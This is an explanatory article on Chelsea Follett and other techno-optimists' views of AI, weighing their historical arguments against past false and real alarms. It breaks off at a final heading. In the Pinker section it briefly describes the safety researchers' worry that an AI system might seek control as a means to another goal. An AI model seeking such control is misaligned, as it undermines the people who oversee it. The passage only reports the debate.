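# Chelsea Follett and the techno-optimists on artificial intelligence

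## Who is Chelsea Follett, and what are progress studies and techno-optimism?

Chelsea Follett is a writer and research fellow at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, D.C. She works on HumanProgress.org, a Cato website that gathers data on long-run improvements in living standards, and has written two books of popular history. Most of her work concerns the past, but she also discusses artificial intelligence (AI) because she sees the fear of it as the latest case of an old resistance to new technology. She and several better-known people with similar views, including the psychologist Steven Pinker and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, are often called techno-optimists. Their main opponents are effective altruists and AI-safety researchers, many of whom think AI could do harm on a scale that earlier technologies could not.

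### Career and books

Follett studied government and English at the College of William & Mary and earned a master's degree in foreign affairs at the University of Virginia, concentrating on international relations and political theory. Forbes put her on its "30 under 30" list for law and policy in 2018, and her articles have appeared in the Wall Street Journal, the Washington Post and other papers, according to her official Cato Institute biography, *Chelsea Follett*.

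Follett was managing editor of HumanProgress.org for some years, and many articles and podcast notes still introduce her that way. Human Progress' *Who We Are* listed her in that role in May 2026, but by August she was a research fellow there. Human Progress' *Our Team* lists Marian Tupy, who founded the site, as editor and Alexander Hammond as deputy editor. Follett signs some of her recent work, including posts in the site's newsletter, as Chelsea Olivia Follett, while Cato's blog and bookshop leave out the middle name.

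Follett also hosts The Human Progress Podcast with Tupy, which had about 80 episodes by mid-2026. Most guests are economists, historians or policy analysts, and the usual subjects are trade, energy, free speech and poverty. Two of Follett's interviews listed in Podfriend's *The Human Progress Podcast* are mainly about AI: one with Will Duffield, a Cato policy analyst, in January 2023, and one with Jay Richards of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, in May 2024. The views of Duffield and Richards are not evidence of Follett's own.

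Follett's first book, *Centers of Progress* (2023), profiles forty cities she considers unusually creative, from ancient Athens to Hangzhou under the Song dynasty. She finds that most reached their peak in peacetime, and that most were populous, open to trade and foreign ideas, and free by the standards of their day. Amsterdam in the Dutch Golden Age is one of her favourite cases, because its printers published Thomas Hobbes, a defender of absolute monarchy, and the city sheltered John Locke, the liberal philosopher. The book covers only successful cities, so it can show that freedom and success often went together, but not that freedom caused the success. That would also require looking at free and peaceful cities that produced nothing remarkable.

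The second book, *The Grim Old Days* (2026), describes everyday life before the Industrial Revolution. Cato announced it for 20 October, and it appeared that autumn. Follett wrote about "my new book" on Cato's blog on 30 October, and Cato held a forum on it on 5 November. At the start of December, Barnes & Noble listed an e-book and a hardcover, though the hardcover was out of stock online.

The book is 536 pages long and goes through life in order, from birth and infancy through food, clothing, sleep, work and dentistry to old age and death. Follett argues against the belief that people lived well before there were factories. She says medieval peasants worked many more days a year than people do now, and she traces the popular claim that they had more leisure than modern workers to an estimate by the historian Gregory Clark, which he later revised. Much of the book consists of anecdotes.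 She told two of them in an interview with the investor Jim O'Shaughnessy, *Progress is the Exception, Not the Rule* (2026): a London law of 1595 forbade men to beat their wives or servants after nine at night, because of the noise, and a temperance society in Hesse in 1600 limited its members to fourteen glasses of wine a day.

Stories like these show what people of the time found acceptable, or at least unsurprising, but not how common a practice was. Follett's demographic evidence is stronger. She points out that parents once had to expect half or more of their children to die before adulthood, and that the chance of living another ten years has since risen at every age. In a very favourable review, *Life in The Grim Old Days*, Zubrin (2026) accepts her picture of the past but says people began to escape it long before the steam engine.

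Follett leaves mostly open the question of why the escape happened. Her epilogue sets out several theories of the Industrial Revolution. Pinker credits the Enlightenment, the economic historian Deirdre McCloskey credits a new respect for people in commerce, and others point to the rivalry among Europe's many small states, which could not risk suppressing useful inventions. Follett told O'Shaughnessy that she hopes readers will "come to the right conclusion", which for her is that free institutions and intellectual freedom were a key driving force. She also said that she wrote the book to counter a wave of nostalgia, which she attributes partly to anxiety about AI.

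### HumanProgress.org and Doomslayer

Tupy launched HumanProgress.org in 2013. He announced it on the Cato Institute's blog after a conference whose speakers included Robert Zoellick, a former president of the World Bank. The Atlas Society's *Cato's HumanProgress.org Quantifies Good News* (2013) reported that the first version sorted its data into eighteen categories, including food, health, housing, energy and violence. Visitors could make their own charts from the data, and the site is still free.

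Human Progress takes all its datasets from outside sources and presents them to counter public opinion, which it considers far gloomier than the facts warrant. Its major funders are the John Templeton Foundation and the Searle Freedom Trust.

The project also takes a position on what causes progress. When Cato asked the John Templeton Foundation for $217,000 to improve the site, it said the aim was to educate the public about the link between progress and economic freedom. The site's figures on infant mortality and calorie intake, most of which come from academic and international bodies, show that life improved, but they don't establish how much of the improvement, if any, is due to free markets. That is a question for economic history, and the site's own advisers disagree about it.

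Doomslayer is the project's newsletter on the publishing platform Substack. It carries the podcast, essays by Tupy, Follett and others, and a weekly "Progress Roundup" of good news by Malcolm Cochran, the digital communications manager. The roundup of 1 March 2026 included items on the falling number of Americans who work at night and on oil companies that drill more with less. Follett also has her own newsletter, Past Imperfect, with the motto "Shattering rose-colored views of the past". Human Progress lists it under *Recommended by Doomslayer*.

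### Julian Simon and the bet with Paul Ehrlich

The outlook of HumanProgress.org owes most to Julian Simon, an American economist who died in 1998. In *The Ultimate Resource* (1981), Simon argued that human ingenuity is the most important resource. When a material grows scarce, its price rises, which gives people a reason to look for new deposits, use less, or find a substitute. In Simon's view, these efforts usually leave the material cheaper than it was before the shortage. A larger population therefore has more people to solve such problems as well as more people to feed. MasterResource, a free-market energy blog, noted when it introduced Cato's new site to its readers that Simon shared David Hume's belief that well-being depends on economic and political freedom. Tupy is a co-author of the Simon Abundance Index, which tracks how affordable basic commodities become as population grows.

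Simon's best-known opponent was Paul Ehrlich, the biologist who predicted mass starvation in *The Population Bomb* (1968). In 1980 Ehrlich and two colleagues made a bet with Simon, choosing five metals (copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten) and buying $200 worth of each on paper. Simon would pay the difference if the basket's inflation-adjusted price had risen by September 1990, and Ehrlich would pay if it had fallen. World population grew by more than 800 million in those ten years, yet the real price of all five metals fell, and Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07.

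The bet has become a favourite story among optimists, and O'Shaughnessy retold it to Follett. Her comments were milder than his. She found the fears of the 1960s and 1970s "somewhat understandable", since world population was growing at an unprecedented rate. She said the famine was prevented because parents had fewer children once they could expect them to survive, and because the Green Revolution, the spread of high-yield crops and modern farming methods, greatly increased harvests. This is better evidence for Simon's view than the bet is. Metal prices swing with recessions and new mines, so Ehrlich could have won a ten-year bet that began in a different year. The bet also concerned only scarcity. Simon's mechanism works through prices, which signal a shortage and reward whoever relieves it, and not every danger has such a price.

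### The movements

Progress studies is a movement to understand why progress happens and how to speed it up. The economist Tyler Cowen and Patrick Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe, coined the name in July 2019 in an essay for *The Atlantic*, "We Need a New Science of Progress". Jason Crawford later turned his blog, The Roots of Progress, into a research institute. Four writers started the magazine *Works in Progress* in 2020, and Alec Stapp and Caleb Watney founded the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, in 2021. Common causes among these groups include cheaper energy, more housing and better ways of funding science.

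Techno-optimism is the view that new technology, left largely unrestricted, does far more good than harm. It is more an attitude than a field of research, and people can work in progress studies without sharing it. Crawford asks how society can manage the downsides and risks of progress as well as how to accelerate it, and the Institute for Progress includes safeguarding humanity's future in its stated mission.

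Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good. Its members have funded malaria nets, campaigns against factory farming, and much of the work on AI risk. AI safety is research and policy meant to prevent serious harm from AI systems. A central part of it is alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend. Some AI-safety researchers worry most about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Effective altruism and AI safety overlap in people and money, but many AI-safety researchers are not effective altruists, and neither group opposes technology in general.

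It is tempting to put Follett, HumanProgress.org and progress studies together in one camp. The word fits loosely. HumanProgress.org is about six years older than the essay that gave progress studies its name, and the two start from different complaints. Tupy and Follett object that people fail to notice how much life has improved. Cowen and many others in progress studies worry that improvement has slowed down since about 1970, at least outside computing. (The evidence for a slowdown in science is itself in dispute, because some measures of it depend heavily on how researchers count citations.)

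HumanProgress.org and progress studies also differ politically. HumanProgress.org's staff are classical liberals who favour free markets, free speech and limited government, and they tend to treat these as the causes of progress. Progress studies includes people with that view, but also supply-side progressives such as the journalist Ezra Klein, who want the state to help build more homes and clean energy. A supply-side progressive and a Cato scholar may agree that a city needs more housing but disagree about what government should do next.

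### Who is connected to whom

Some of Follett's links to other optimists are documented. She told O'Shaughnessy that Pinker sits on the advisory board of HumanProgress.org, and the site's list confirms it. The board also includes the science writer Matt Ridley, McCloskey, and the economic historian Joel Mokyr, a 2025 Nobel laureate. A seat on the board does not imply agreement on policy, let alone on AI. Another member, the economist Angus Deaton, has written at length about the failures of American capitalism, and the list still includes Deepak Lal, who died in 2020.

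The podcast provides weaker ties. Tupy interviewed Cowen about the American New Right in May 2025 and Pinker about meaning in a secular age in March 2026. Doomslayer also recommends Crawford's newsletter to its subscribers.

HumanProgress.org has a more direct link with the Pessimists Archive, a separate project that produces a podcast about past fears of new technology. It republished a 2020 episode with Ridley among the guests. The host, Jason Feifer, asks why technology panics, meaning widespread alarm about a new technology that later looks exaggerated, keep recurring. The psychologist Amy Orben tells him that while studying social media and teenagers, she found a 1941 medical article on children's "addiction" to radio and recognised the argument she had been having for three years. In her account, a new device changes how children behave, politicians use it as a simple explanation for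 a larger problem, and scientists then study it from scratch, too slowly to settle the matter and with little attention to earlier scares. Another guest, the technology columnist Kevin Roose, partly disagrees and thinks it useful to ask what could go wrong with a new technology.

Andreessen does not sit on the advisory board, but his opinion of technology is similar to Follett's. He set it out in "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" (2023), which he wrote as the co-founder of a venture-capital firm that invests in AI.

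## What does Follett say about AI, and does the history support it?

Follett made her fullest known statement on AI on 21 May 2026, late in an interview about *The Grim Old Days* on Jim O'Shaughnessy's podcast, Infinite Loops. He asked her what the biggest obstacle now is for people who argue for progress and innovation. "I think right now the big battle is probably fear of AI," she said.

### Why Follett thinks people fear AI

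Follett gives two reasons for the fear. One is that people have a psychological bias against change. The other is that established firms, professions and authorities fight any technology that threatens them, even one that would leave most people better off.

After O'Shaughnessy gave kings, chief executives and guilds as examples of incumbents, Follett added taxi companies. She said Uber and Lyft once had to compete with taxi companies protected by regulation. Now that Uber and Lyft are profitable, she said, they have become incumbents themselves and are trying to use regulation to block self-driving cars, such as those of Waymo, a sister company of Google. She expects self-driving cars to be more convenient than ordinary ones and to cause far fewer deaths. She sees the "incredible amount of pushback" against AI as another case of incumbents behaving this way.

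Follett thinks anxiety about AI is one cause of the nostalgia she wrote her book to counter. She sees this nostalgia online on both the far left and the far right, and calls it a "longing for a past that never was".

Follett concedes that creative destruction, the process by which innovation replaces older firms and jobs with new ones, does destroy something, and that someone usually loses even when society as a whole gains. She doesn't say what, if anything, should be done for the losers. She also concedes that the overpopulation fears of the 1960s and 1970s were understandable, which weakens her account of AI a little. If people in 1970 could worry about population because of the evidence in front of them, people today can worry about AI for the same reason, and bias and self-interest are not the only possible explanations.

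Follett said nothing in the interview about AI systems themselves causing a catastrophe, which is what many AI-safety researchers worry about most. Her examples concern firms and jobs. It was O'Shaughnessy who brought up fire and electricity, dangerous technologies that people made safer with rules and inventions such as the fire escape instead of banning them. Follett replied that she couldn't agree more, but went on to discuss whether optimism makes people complacent. (She thinks it doesn't, since evidence of past progress encourages people to attempt more of it.)

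At the end, O'Shaughnessy asked Follett which two ideas she would plant in everyone's mind, and she chose social freedom and economic freedom. She said economic freedom included "not overregulating AI" and letting companies build data centres, which could improve living standards "perhaps beyond what we can even imagine right now". This fits badly with the taxi comparison. Uber changed how people get across town, and the worst it could do to taxi drivers was put them out of work. If AI can change life as much as Follett suggests, its harms could also be much larger than Uber's.

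### Her writing and her podcast guests

Little of Follett's best-known writing is about AI. Cato's short description of her new book covers only preindustrial life, and she introduced the book on Cato's blog as a true scary story for Halloween. Another Cato article, *Artificial Intelligence Is Scary*, is easy to mistake for Follett's but is by Rikki Schlott. Schlott (2026) calls history a helpful guide to a technology that threatens to upend how people live, work and even think, and Follett would probably agree.

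The podcast offers more on AI, though mostly from guests. According to the directory *Explore every episode of the podcast The Human Progress Podcast*, Follett spoke in August 2022 to Jason Feifer, host of the podcast Build For Tomorrow, about why people fear change and how they can embrace it. That was several months before ChatGPT was released, so the idea of a general bias against change appeared in her work before the current argument about AI. In an episode dated 7 January 2023, she and Will Duffield, who studies speech and internet governance at Cato, discussed recent advances in AI, how these could improve people's lives, and the problems they might cause.

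Human Progress sent newsletter subscribers an abridged transcript of Follett's interview with Jay Richards, *Human Work in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, in May 2024. But Richards says in it "here we are in 2022", and Follett mentions ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November of that year. Unless Richards had the year wrong, they recorded it in the last weeks of 2022. Both of Follett's main AI episodes therefore seem to date from the first weeks after ChatGPT's release.

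Follett mostly asked questions. She said people were "more afraid than ever" of losing their jobs to technology, then asked whether this time was different and whether AI would take over creative work such as writing. In the full transcript, Human Progress' *Human Work in the Age of Smart Machines*, she said Richards would explain why "he thinks" what he does about robots and AI. The newsletter omitted "he thinks" and advertised a discussion of why these technologies "won't lead to widespread unemployment".

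Richards argues mainly against the lump-of-labour fallacy, the belief that there is a fixed amount of work to do. Almost everyone lived and worked on farms when the United States was founded, he says, and fewer than 2% of Americans work on them now. If the amount of work were fixed, nearly everyone else would be unemployed. But more efficient production makes goods cheaper, which leaves people with money to spend on other things, and making those things creates jobs. He adds that a group of scientists wrongly warned President Lyndon Johnson in the 1960s that a "cybernetic revolution" would take all the jobs.

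He also denies that AI systems could be agents, comparing them to a tractor, which he says will never become an ox however good it gets. He calls the term artificial intelligence "almost all marketing hype" for algorithms that run statistics, and says such systems have no will, self-consciousness or first-person perspective.

The tractor is a poor example for Richards's purpose. It never became an ox, but farmers who bought one stopped needing oxen. The United States had roughly 26 million horses and mules during the First World War and about 3 million by 1960, even though the economy had grown enormously and there was far more hauling to do. Richards is right that the amount of work isn't fixed, but people may not always be the cheapest way to do the new work, just as horses were not. His better point is that people often want a human being to do something even when a machine would cost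 less, as with handmade shoes. It's unclear how many jobs that preference can support.

AI agents have since become ordinary products. In engineering, an agent is a system that takes a goal, plans the steps, uses software tools and checks its own results with little supervision. By late 2026 such systems often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. This does not refute Richards on consciousness, but employers pay for finished work, and a system may be able to finish it without a first-person perspective. Richards did suggest in the interview that AI was likely to replace some of what coders do, and that prediction has held up well.

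He is also more worried about the transition than Follett is. He says the move from farm to factory took generations, whereas the industry that made and repaired 8-track tapes and players vanished within his lifetime. Industries that employ hundreds of thousands of people could now disappear quickly. There may be more jobs in two years, he says, but telling those people so "still doesn't solve the problem". He opposes a universal basic income because he thinks it would pay people not to work, and he recommends a broad education with technical skills on the side.

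Economic history gives some support to this worry. The economic historian Robert Allen estimates that output per worker in Britain rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%. Britain's workers did eventually become much richer, but too late for many who lived through those sixty years.

### Taxis, data centres and the incumbent argument

Follett's account of the taxi business is too simple. People with something to lose do resist driverless cars, as she says, but they are mainly workers rather than the companies she named. Uber began offering rides in Waymo's cars in Austin and Atlanta in 2025, and Lyft signed a partnership with Waymo. A company that connects passengers with cars can make money with or without a driver, but its drivers need the work. Much of the organised resistance has come from them and from unions such as the Teamsters, which have campaigned for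 laws requiring a human on board.

Follett's claim about safety is better supported. Waymo's own researchers reported in 2025 that across 56.7 million miles its driverless cars had about 85% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had in the same places. The company has an interest in the result, but the difference is large and such crashes are hard to hide. Deaths are harder to compare because they are rare. On American roads about 1.2 people die for every 100 million miles driven, so a fleet would have to cover about 250 million miles without a single death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was lower. Follett's forecast that deaths "will likely drop significantly" is therefore a reasonable inference from the injury figures.

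The forecast is also about self-driving cars that work well, and some have not. In October 2023 a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors company, dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet in San Francisco. California suspended Cruise's permit. The regulators were not protecting an incumbent from competition, and Waymo continued to operate in the same city.

Opposition to data centres is even harder to blame on incumbents, because most residents who object to one nearby have no competing business to protect, even if they are wrong about what it will do to their electricity bills. IAPP's *What can history teach us about data center resistance* cites a survey in which 69% of Democrats, 54% of Republicans and 53% of independents opposed data centres in their area. Hundreds of American jurisdictions have adopted or begun some kind of pause, ban or restriction, and New York became the first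 state to impose a one-year moratorium on data centres over 20 megawatts.

Follett can say that these residents have the general bias against change, but that explanation could be applied to any opponent of any technology. If critics with something to lose count as incumbents and all other critics count as biased, no critic could be evidence against the theory. A critic's motive also doesn't determine whether the criticism is right. A taxi company that demands background checks for Uber drivers may only want fewer competitors, but passengers still have to decide whether the checks are a good idea.

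Brookings' *We should all be Luddites* (2025) argues that the Luddites, the English textile workers who broke machines in the 1810s, were really concerned about who controlled the machines and what the machines did to people. They are usually cited as an example of blind hostility to technology. The paper applies the same argument to companies that deploy AI without consulting anyone. If that is right, some opponents of AI would accept the technology on different terms, and attributing their opposition to bias against change overlooks what they want.

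The claim about nostalgia has a similar weakness. *AI has lots of people digging out their iPods* (Boles, 2026) connects AI with a return to older devices, but Apple launched the iPod in 2001, and missing it doesn't mean wanting to return to preindustrial life. Boles quotes the remark that the tech moguls' future is "not necessarily a vision we've all bought into". Someone can accept everything Follett says about preindustrial life and still dislike that future. The gains since 1700 also give people more to lose if something goes badly wrong.

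### Do past panics make AI less dangerous?

Follett told O'Shaughnessy that predictions of doom keep appearing and failing, and that people may be prone to them. She was talking about religious prophecies, overpopulation and climate change, but her later remark that resistance to AI repeats an old pattern invites the conclusion that the alarm about AI is probably wrong too, because alarms about new technology usually have been.

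The strength of this inference depends first on how fairly the alarms were chosen. Follett mentioned people who said climate change would make the world uninhabitable in twelve years, and added that this didn't happen. If she meant the slogan that spread after a United Nations climate report in 2018, the twelve years are not over. The report said that carbon dioxide emissions would have to fall by about 45% from their 2010 level by 2030 to keep warming to 1.5°C. It did not predict an uninhabitable world.

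Lists of failed alarms also leave out the warnings that proved correct. In 1924 five workers died after making a lead additive for petrol at a New Jersey refinery, and public-health scientists, including Alice Hamilton, warned that leaded petrol would also poison the public. The manufacturers kept selling it for decades, and the United States did not ban it completely for road vehicles until 1996. This is nearly the opposite of Follett's pattern, because large companies promoted the new technology and the people who raised the alarm were right.

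Thomas Midgley, the General Motors chemist who developed leaded petrol, also helped to develop CFCs, gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet radiation. British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica in 1985, and two years later governments agreed to cut CFC production. The layer is now slowly recovering. The worst never came because governments acted on the warning, but anyone who looked only at the outcome could mistake it for a false alarm.

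Follett's favourite example is the Green Revolution, which she credits with helping to prevent the famine that Ehrlich predicted. Norman Borlaug, the agronomist who did more than anyone to bring it about, was deeply worried about population growth, and in his 1970 Nobel lecture he called the achievement a temporary success. Ehrlich's forecast was wrong, but the fear of famine was one reason people worked so hard to prevent it.

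Suppose, though, that someone collected forty alarms fairly and found that none ended in catastrophe. If each case had the same chance *p* of catastrophe, independent of the others, the chance of getting through all forty would be (1 − *p*)^40. If *p* is 1%, this is about 67%, so a clean record is likely. But even if *p* is 7.2%, there is still a 5% chance of a clean record. Forty safe outcomes therefore rule out, at the usual 95% level of confidence, only risks above about 7% per case. This is only an upper limit, and the true risk could be close to zero. Lowering the limit below 1% would take 299 safe cases.

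The calculation also favors the optimist. Many famous panics, such as those over radio, television and video games, overlap, so they are not fully independent. Few of them concerned anything that could have killed large numbers of people, and the safe arrival of the bicycle is weak evidence that the next pathogen or weapon will be safe. Michael Nielsen (2024), a scientist who worked on AI in the 2010s, writes that deeper understanding of the world gives people ever more power to improve it and to damage it. If he is right, the chance of catastrophe is not the same in every case, and the early cases are a poor guide to the later ones.

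Extinction raises a further difficulty, because nobody survives to record it. Suppose a thousand planets each develop forty dangerous technologies. If each technology has a 1% chance of wiping out its inventors, about 670 planets survive. If the chance is 7%, about 55 do. In both cases, historians on every surviving planet look back on forty dangerous technologies and no extinctions. Philosophers disagree about how much this matters, since being alive to look back is itself more likely where the risk is low. The problem also doesn't apply to smaller disasters, because a technology that killed ten million people would leave plenty of witnesses. History contains few such cases outside war.

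Follett's side can still fairly reply that the record shifts the burden of proof. If people raise the alarm about nearly every new technology, harmful or not, then an alarm is almost no evidence of danger, however many people share it. Those who want to restrict a technology should have to explain how it would cause harm and give some evidence. False alarms also do harm. If Waymo's figures are even roughly right, each year of needless delay to self-driving cars means avoidable deaths and injuries.

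This is a fair demand, and past critics have sometimes met it. Molina and Rowland offered a chemical mechanism that other scientists could test. How much evidence is enough also depends on how large the harm would be. Few people would board a plane with a 1% chance of crashing, even if its last forty flights had all landed safely.

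## What do Follett's allies say about AI, and where do they differ?

Marian Tupy, Steven Pinker, Marc Andreessen and Pessimists Archive founder Louis Anslow agree with Follett that people fear new technology more than they should. They disagree about how powerful AI can become and how far governments should regulate it. Pinker and Andreessen have written about AI at length. Tupy is best known for work on natural resources, and readers have to infer much of his view of AI from his writing on economics.

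### Tupy and the price of things in hours of work

Tupy wrote *Superabundance* (2022) with the economist Gale Pooley. They take up Julian Simon's argument but measure cost by "time price", the time a person must work to buy something, which is its price divided by hourly income. If a bag of coffee costs $12 and a worker earns $24 an hour, its time price is thirty minutes. If the price later doubles to $24 while the wage triples to $72, the time price falls to twenty minutes.

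Tupy and Pooley followed fifty basic commodities from 1980 to 2018 and found that their average time price fell by about 72%. The work that bought one basket in 1980 bought about three and a half in 2018. World population grew by 71% over the same years, so they multiply 3.5 by 1.71 and conclude that resources became about six times as abundant for humanity as a whole. But even if time prices had not changed, this method would show abundance rising by 71% because there were more people. The impressive fall in time prices is the better evidence.

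The two men don't think that population growth is enough. In its review of the book, Human Progress lists free markets, free speech and economic freedom as the other conditions, since people need to be able to act on their ideas. On this theory AI looks very promising, because ideas make resources cheaper and AI systems that do research could supply more ideas even in countries where the population is shrinking. But that would also weaken Simon's claim that people are the ultimate resource, because abundance would depend less on having more of them.

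Time prices also show how AI could make people poorer while making goods cheaper. Suppose AI cuts the price of a loaf from $3 to $1.50 but also cuts a clerk's wage from $30 an hour to $10. The clerk used to work six minutes to buy the loaf and now works nine. If the clerk loses the job, there is no wage to divide the price by. Tupy's optimism about goods therefore depends on what happens to wages, and the record from 1980 to 2018 isn't enough to predict wages under a technology that may do much of the work itself.

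Tupy's recent signed work is mostly about subjects other than AI. Tupy (2026) argues in *Wealth Taxes, Competition, and Long-Term Prosperity* that competition between jurisdictions encourages innovation. Applied to AI, the argument would favour letting states and countries try different rules, so that a bad rule in one place does not stop progress everywhere. It works less well for harms that cross borders, because a country with strict rules on AI-assisted hacking gains little if the hackers work from a country with none.

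Tupy's colleagues have been more direct about AI. After January's World Economic Forum meeting in Davos, Human Progress' *The Psychology of an AI Utopia* (2026) raised the possibility that AI is something like the early internet, rather than a route to utopia or an existential threat. At Cato, Huddleston (2026) says in *No, AI Is Not About to End the World* that there are ways to balance AI's risks without shutting down innovation. Tupy may well agree, but neither piece is evidence of what he expects from AI.

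### Pinker on reason and the drive to dominate

Pinker credits progress less to markets and more to the Enlightenment. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018) he argues that life improved because people used reason and science to make one another better off, and because institutions such as democratic government, courts, universities and a free press helped them correct their mistakes. He thinks progress depends on people noticing problems and working on them, and he expects them to do the same with AI, as engineers do when they test a product and fix its faults.

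He also argues in the book that being intelligent doesn't make something want power. He defines intelligence as the ability to find means to a goal, which must come from elsewhere. Human goals came from natural selection, which often rewarded those who dominated others. Engineers build AI systems for their own purposes, so Pinker sees no reason the systems would want to dominate anyone. He adds, half as a joke, that women are an advanced form of intelligence that evolved without the urge to conquer.

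The first part of this argument is sound, and many AI-safety researchers accept it. A chess program can play brilliantly without any drive to rule. But these researchers usually worry that a system could seek control as a means to some other goal, which would not require an inborn drive to dominate.

On 20 September 2026, Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who helped write the AI forecast "AI 2027", challenged Pinker on X to a public debate. Pinker (2026) declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* because he considers such debates "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool". He had taken part in only one, with Matt Ridley, and did not find it edifying, although they won. He apologised for any offence and praised Alexander's brilliance and integrity, but still called most of the doom scenarios preposterous.

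Pinker's main claim about what AI can do, also in the letter, is that any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and that its knowledge of the world is limited by what observation and experiment can supply. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) replies that Pinker has used this view to make a series of bad forecasts. By Alexander's account, Pinker doubted in 2022 that larger language models would overcome simple failures, such as being unable to add one trophy to two, but GPT-4 could do it. In 2023 Pinker said of AI, "I doubt it will improve exponentially". An unreleased OpenAI model has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

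Alexander is right about the forecasts. He also points out that the models best at translation tend to be best at sonnets and political forecasting too, often without special training in either. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that each system is good only at its own kind of problem. The point about observation is stronger. A model can prove a theorem without a laboratory, but someone still has to test a new drug on patients, and the test takes time however clever its designer is.

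In his newest essay, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, published on 23 November, Pinker (2026) refers back to the scepticism of his 2018 book and distinguishes AI safety from AI doom. He still does not accept Alexander's view. A few days later, in *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up*, Shermer (2026) introduced him on his podcast as someone who thinks the arguments for extinction need much more scrutiny.

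Pinker is more willing to see AI regulated than his reputation as an optimist might suggest. Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satire in Rand's voice, complains that Pinker and Alexander both think AI is dangerous and want governments to regulate it without banning it. According to Robbins, Pinker's safeguards include legal liability and payment for harm. This looks more like a change of emphasis than a change of mind, since Pinker already treated safety as a normal part of engineering in 2018.

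### The Pessimists Archive

Anslow works with newspaper clippings. He collects old articles that warned against technologies people now take for granted, and republishes them online for readers to compare with the worries of today. The computer scientist Andrew Ng, in an endorsement on the Pessimists Archive website, mentions electricity, bicycles, elevators and radio. Pinker calls the archive "invaluable" there. (Jason Feifer's podcast once shared its name and later became Build For Tomorrow.)

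A single newspaper clipping from the 1950s is enough to prove that an earlier generation worried about thinking machines, but it is poor evidence of how common the fear was, because newspapers print unusual opinions as well as popular ones. To find that out, a researcher would have to count both the hopeful and the alarmed articles in a fixed sample of papers.

Anslow also blames the alarm on "seven deadly cynics", groups that he believes hold back every new technology and now threaten AI, according to *New Podcast*, Stephen McBride's notice of an interview with Anslow. McBride co-founded the Rational Optimist Society, whose newsletter has the heading "Optimists Make Money". Another complaint is that people who spread fear never face consequences for being wrong. That is often true, but people who wrongly dismiss a danger seldom face them either.

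Anslow's seven groups could make Follett's account of bias and self-interest more precise, but only if some critics of technology fit none of them. Otherwise people can use his scheme, like her account, to explain away any objection.

Anslow does allow for at least one exception. In a second interview, which McBride advertised as being about "the only AI fear to take seriously", Anslow discussed a "Frankenstein fallacy", a "Three P's" framework for predicting panics, and ways to predict real risks more accurately. McBride doesn't name the fear in the notice, but the exception means that Anslow doesn't think a long history of false alarms is enough to dismiss every new one.

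### Andreessen's two essays

Andreessen published "Why AI Will Save the World" in June 2023. Shin (2023), a reporter for Fortune, described it as a 7,000-word manifesto on how AI will improve everyone's life. Shin reported later that month that Andreessen wrote it because he thought a "hysterical freakout" about AI had reached Washington.

Andreessen's essay starts from the observation that more intelligent people tend to do better at almost everything, including school, work and health. Human intelligence also produced the science and technology of the modern world. Andreessen argues that AI can extend that intelligence and so improve nearly everything intelligence has already improved. He imagines a patient AI tutor for every child and an AI assistant for every scientist, doctor and political leader.

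Some of this doesn't follow. A clever applicant often gets a job because the other applicants are less clever, and that advantage disappears if AI helps all of them equally. The argument is much stronger for medicine and science, where one person's discovery can benefit everybody.

Andreessen compares opposition to AI with support for Prohibition, which came from "Baptists", who sincerely believed that alcohol was harmful, and "bootleggers", who made money from the ban. Follett also pairs bias with self-interest, but Andreessen's bootleggers, unlike her incumbents, are heads of AI companies who want regulation to protect them from start-ups and free, open-source models. If he is right, some incumbents are promoting AI while asking for rules, a case that Follett's taxi story doesn't cover.

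As an investor in AI, he profits from the absence of regulation. His firm, Andreessen Horowitz, helped to launch Leading the Future in 2025, a political fund with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation of AI. The firm, which calls itself a16z, sums up his position as open markets rather than regulation (a16z, 2023).

Andreessen (2023) published a more sweeping essay, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, in October 2023, four months after the first essay. He says growth has only three sources: population, natural resources and technology. He argues that populations in rich countries are shrinking and the use of resources has "sharp limits", so only technology can keep growth going forever. He calls AI a "universal problem solver" and wants to combine it with cheap energy until most goods cost almost nothing. He thinks high employment is guaranteed at any level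 of technology by comparative advantage, the economic principle that people gain by specialising in whatever they do least badly compared with others. The principle implies that people will have something worth selling, but not that they will earn enough from it to live on.

In the most disputed passage, Andreessen writes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and that deaths which AI could have prevented are "a form of murder". He has a serious point, because slowing a technology that saves lives does have victims, even if nobody can name them. But calling these deaths murder would also mean condemning a regulator who makes a company test a drug before selling it.

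Andreessen also counts only the lives that AI would save. If faster AI would save a million people a year, a one-year pause would mean a million more deaths. But if the pause also lowered the chance of a disaster that kills all eight billion people by more than 1 in 8,000, it would save more lives than it lost, on average. Andreessen can reply that the danger is imaginary or that a pause would do nothing about it. Either reply might be correct, but he would need to argue for it separately, because the deaths caused by delay aren't evidence for either one.

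Andreessen seems to stand by the essay. His firm reposted the podcast episode about it, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz* (2023), on 1 January 2026.

The *Manifesto* has close links to HumanProgress.org. Andreessen quotes Tupy near the top on how slowly life changed before the eighteenth century. At the end he lists 56 "patron saints" of techno-optimism, including Tupy, Simon, the Pessimists Archive's account on X, and three of the site's advisers, Ridley, Deirdre McCloskey and Joel Mokyr. Pinker and Follett are not on the list. Being listed does not imply endorsement, since the list also includes Adam Smith, who died in 1790, and John Galt, a character in a novel by Ayn Rand.

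### What they share and where they part

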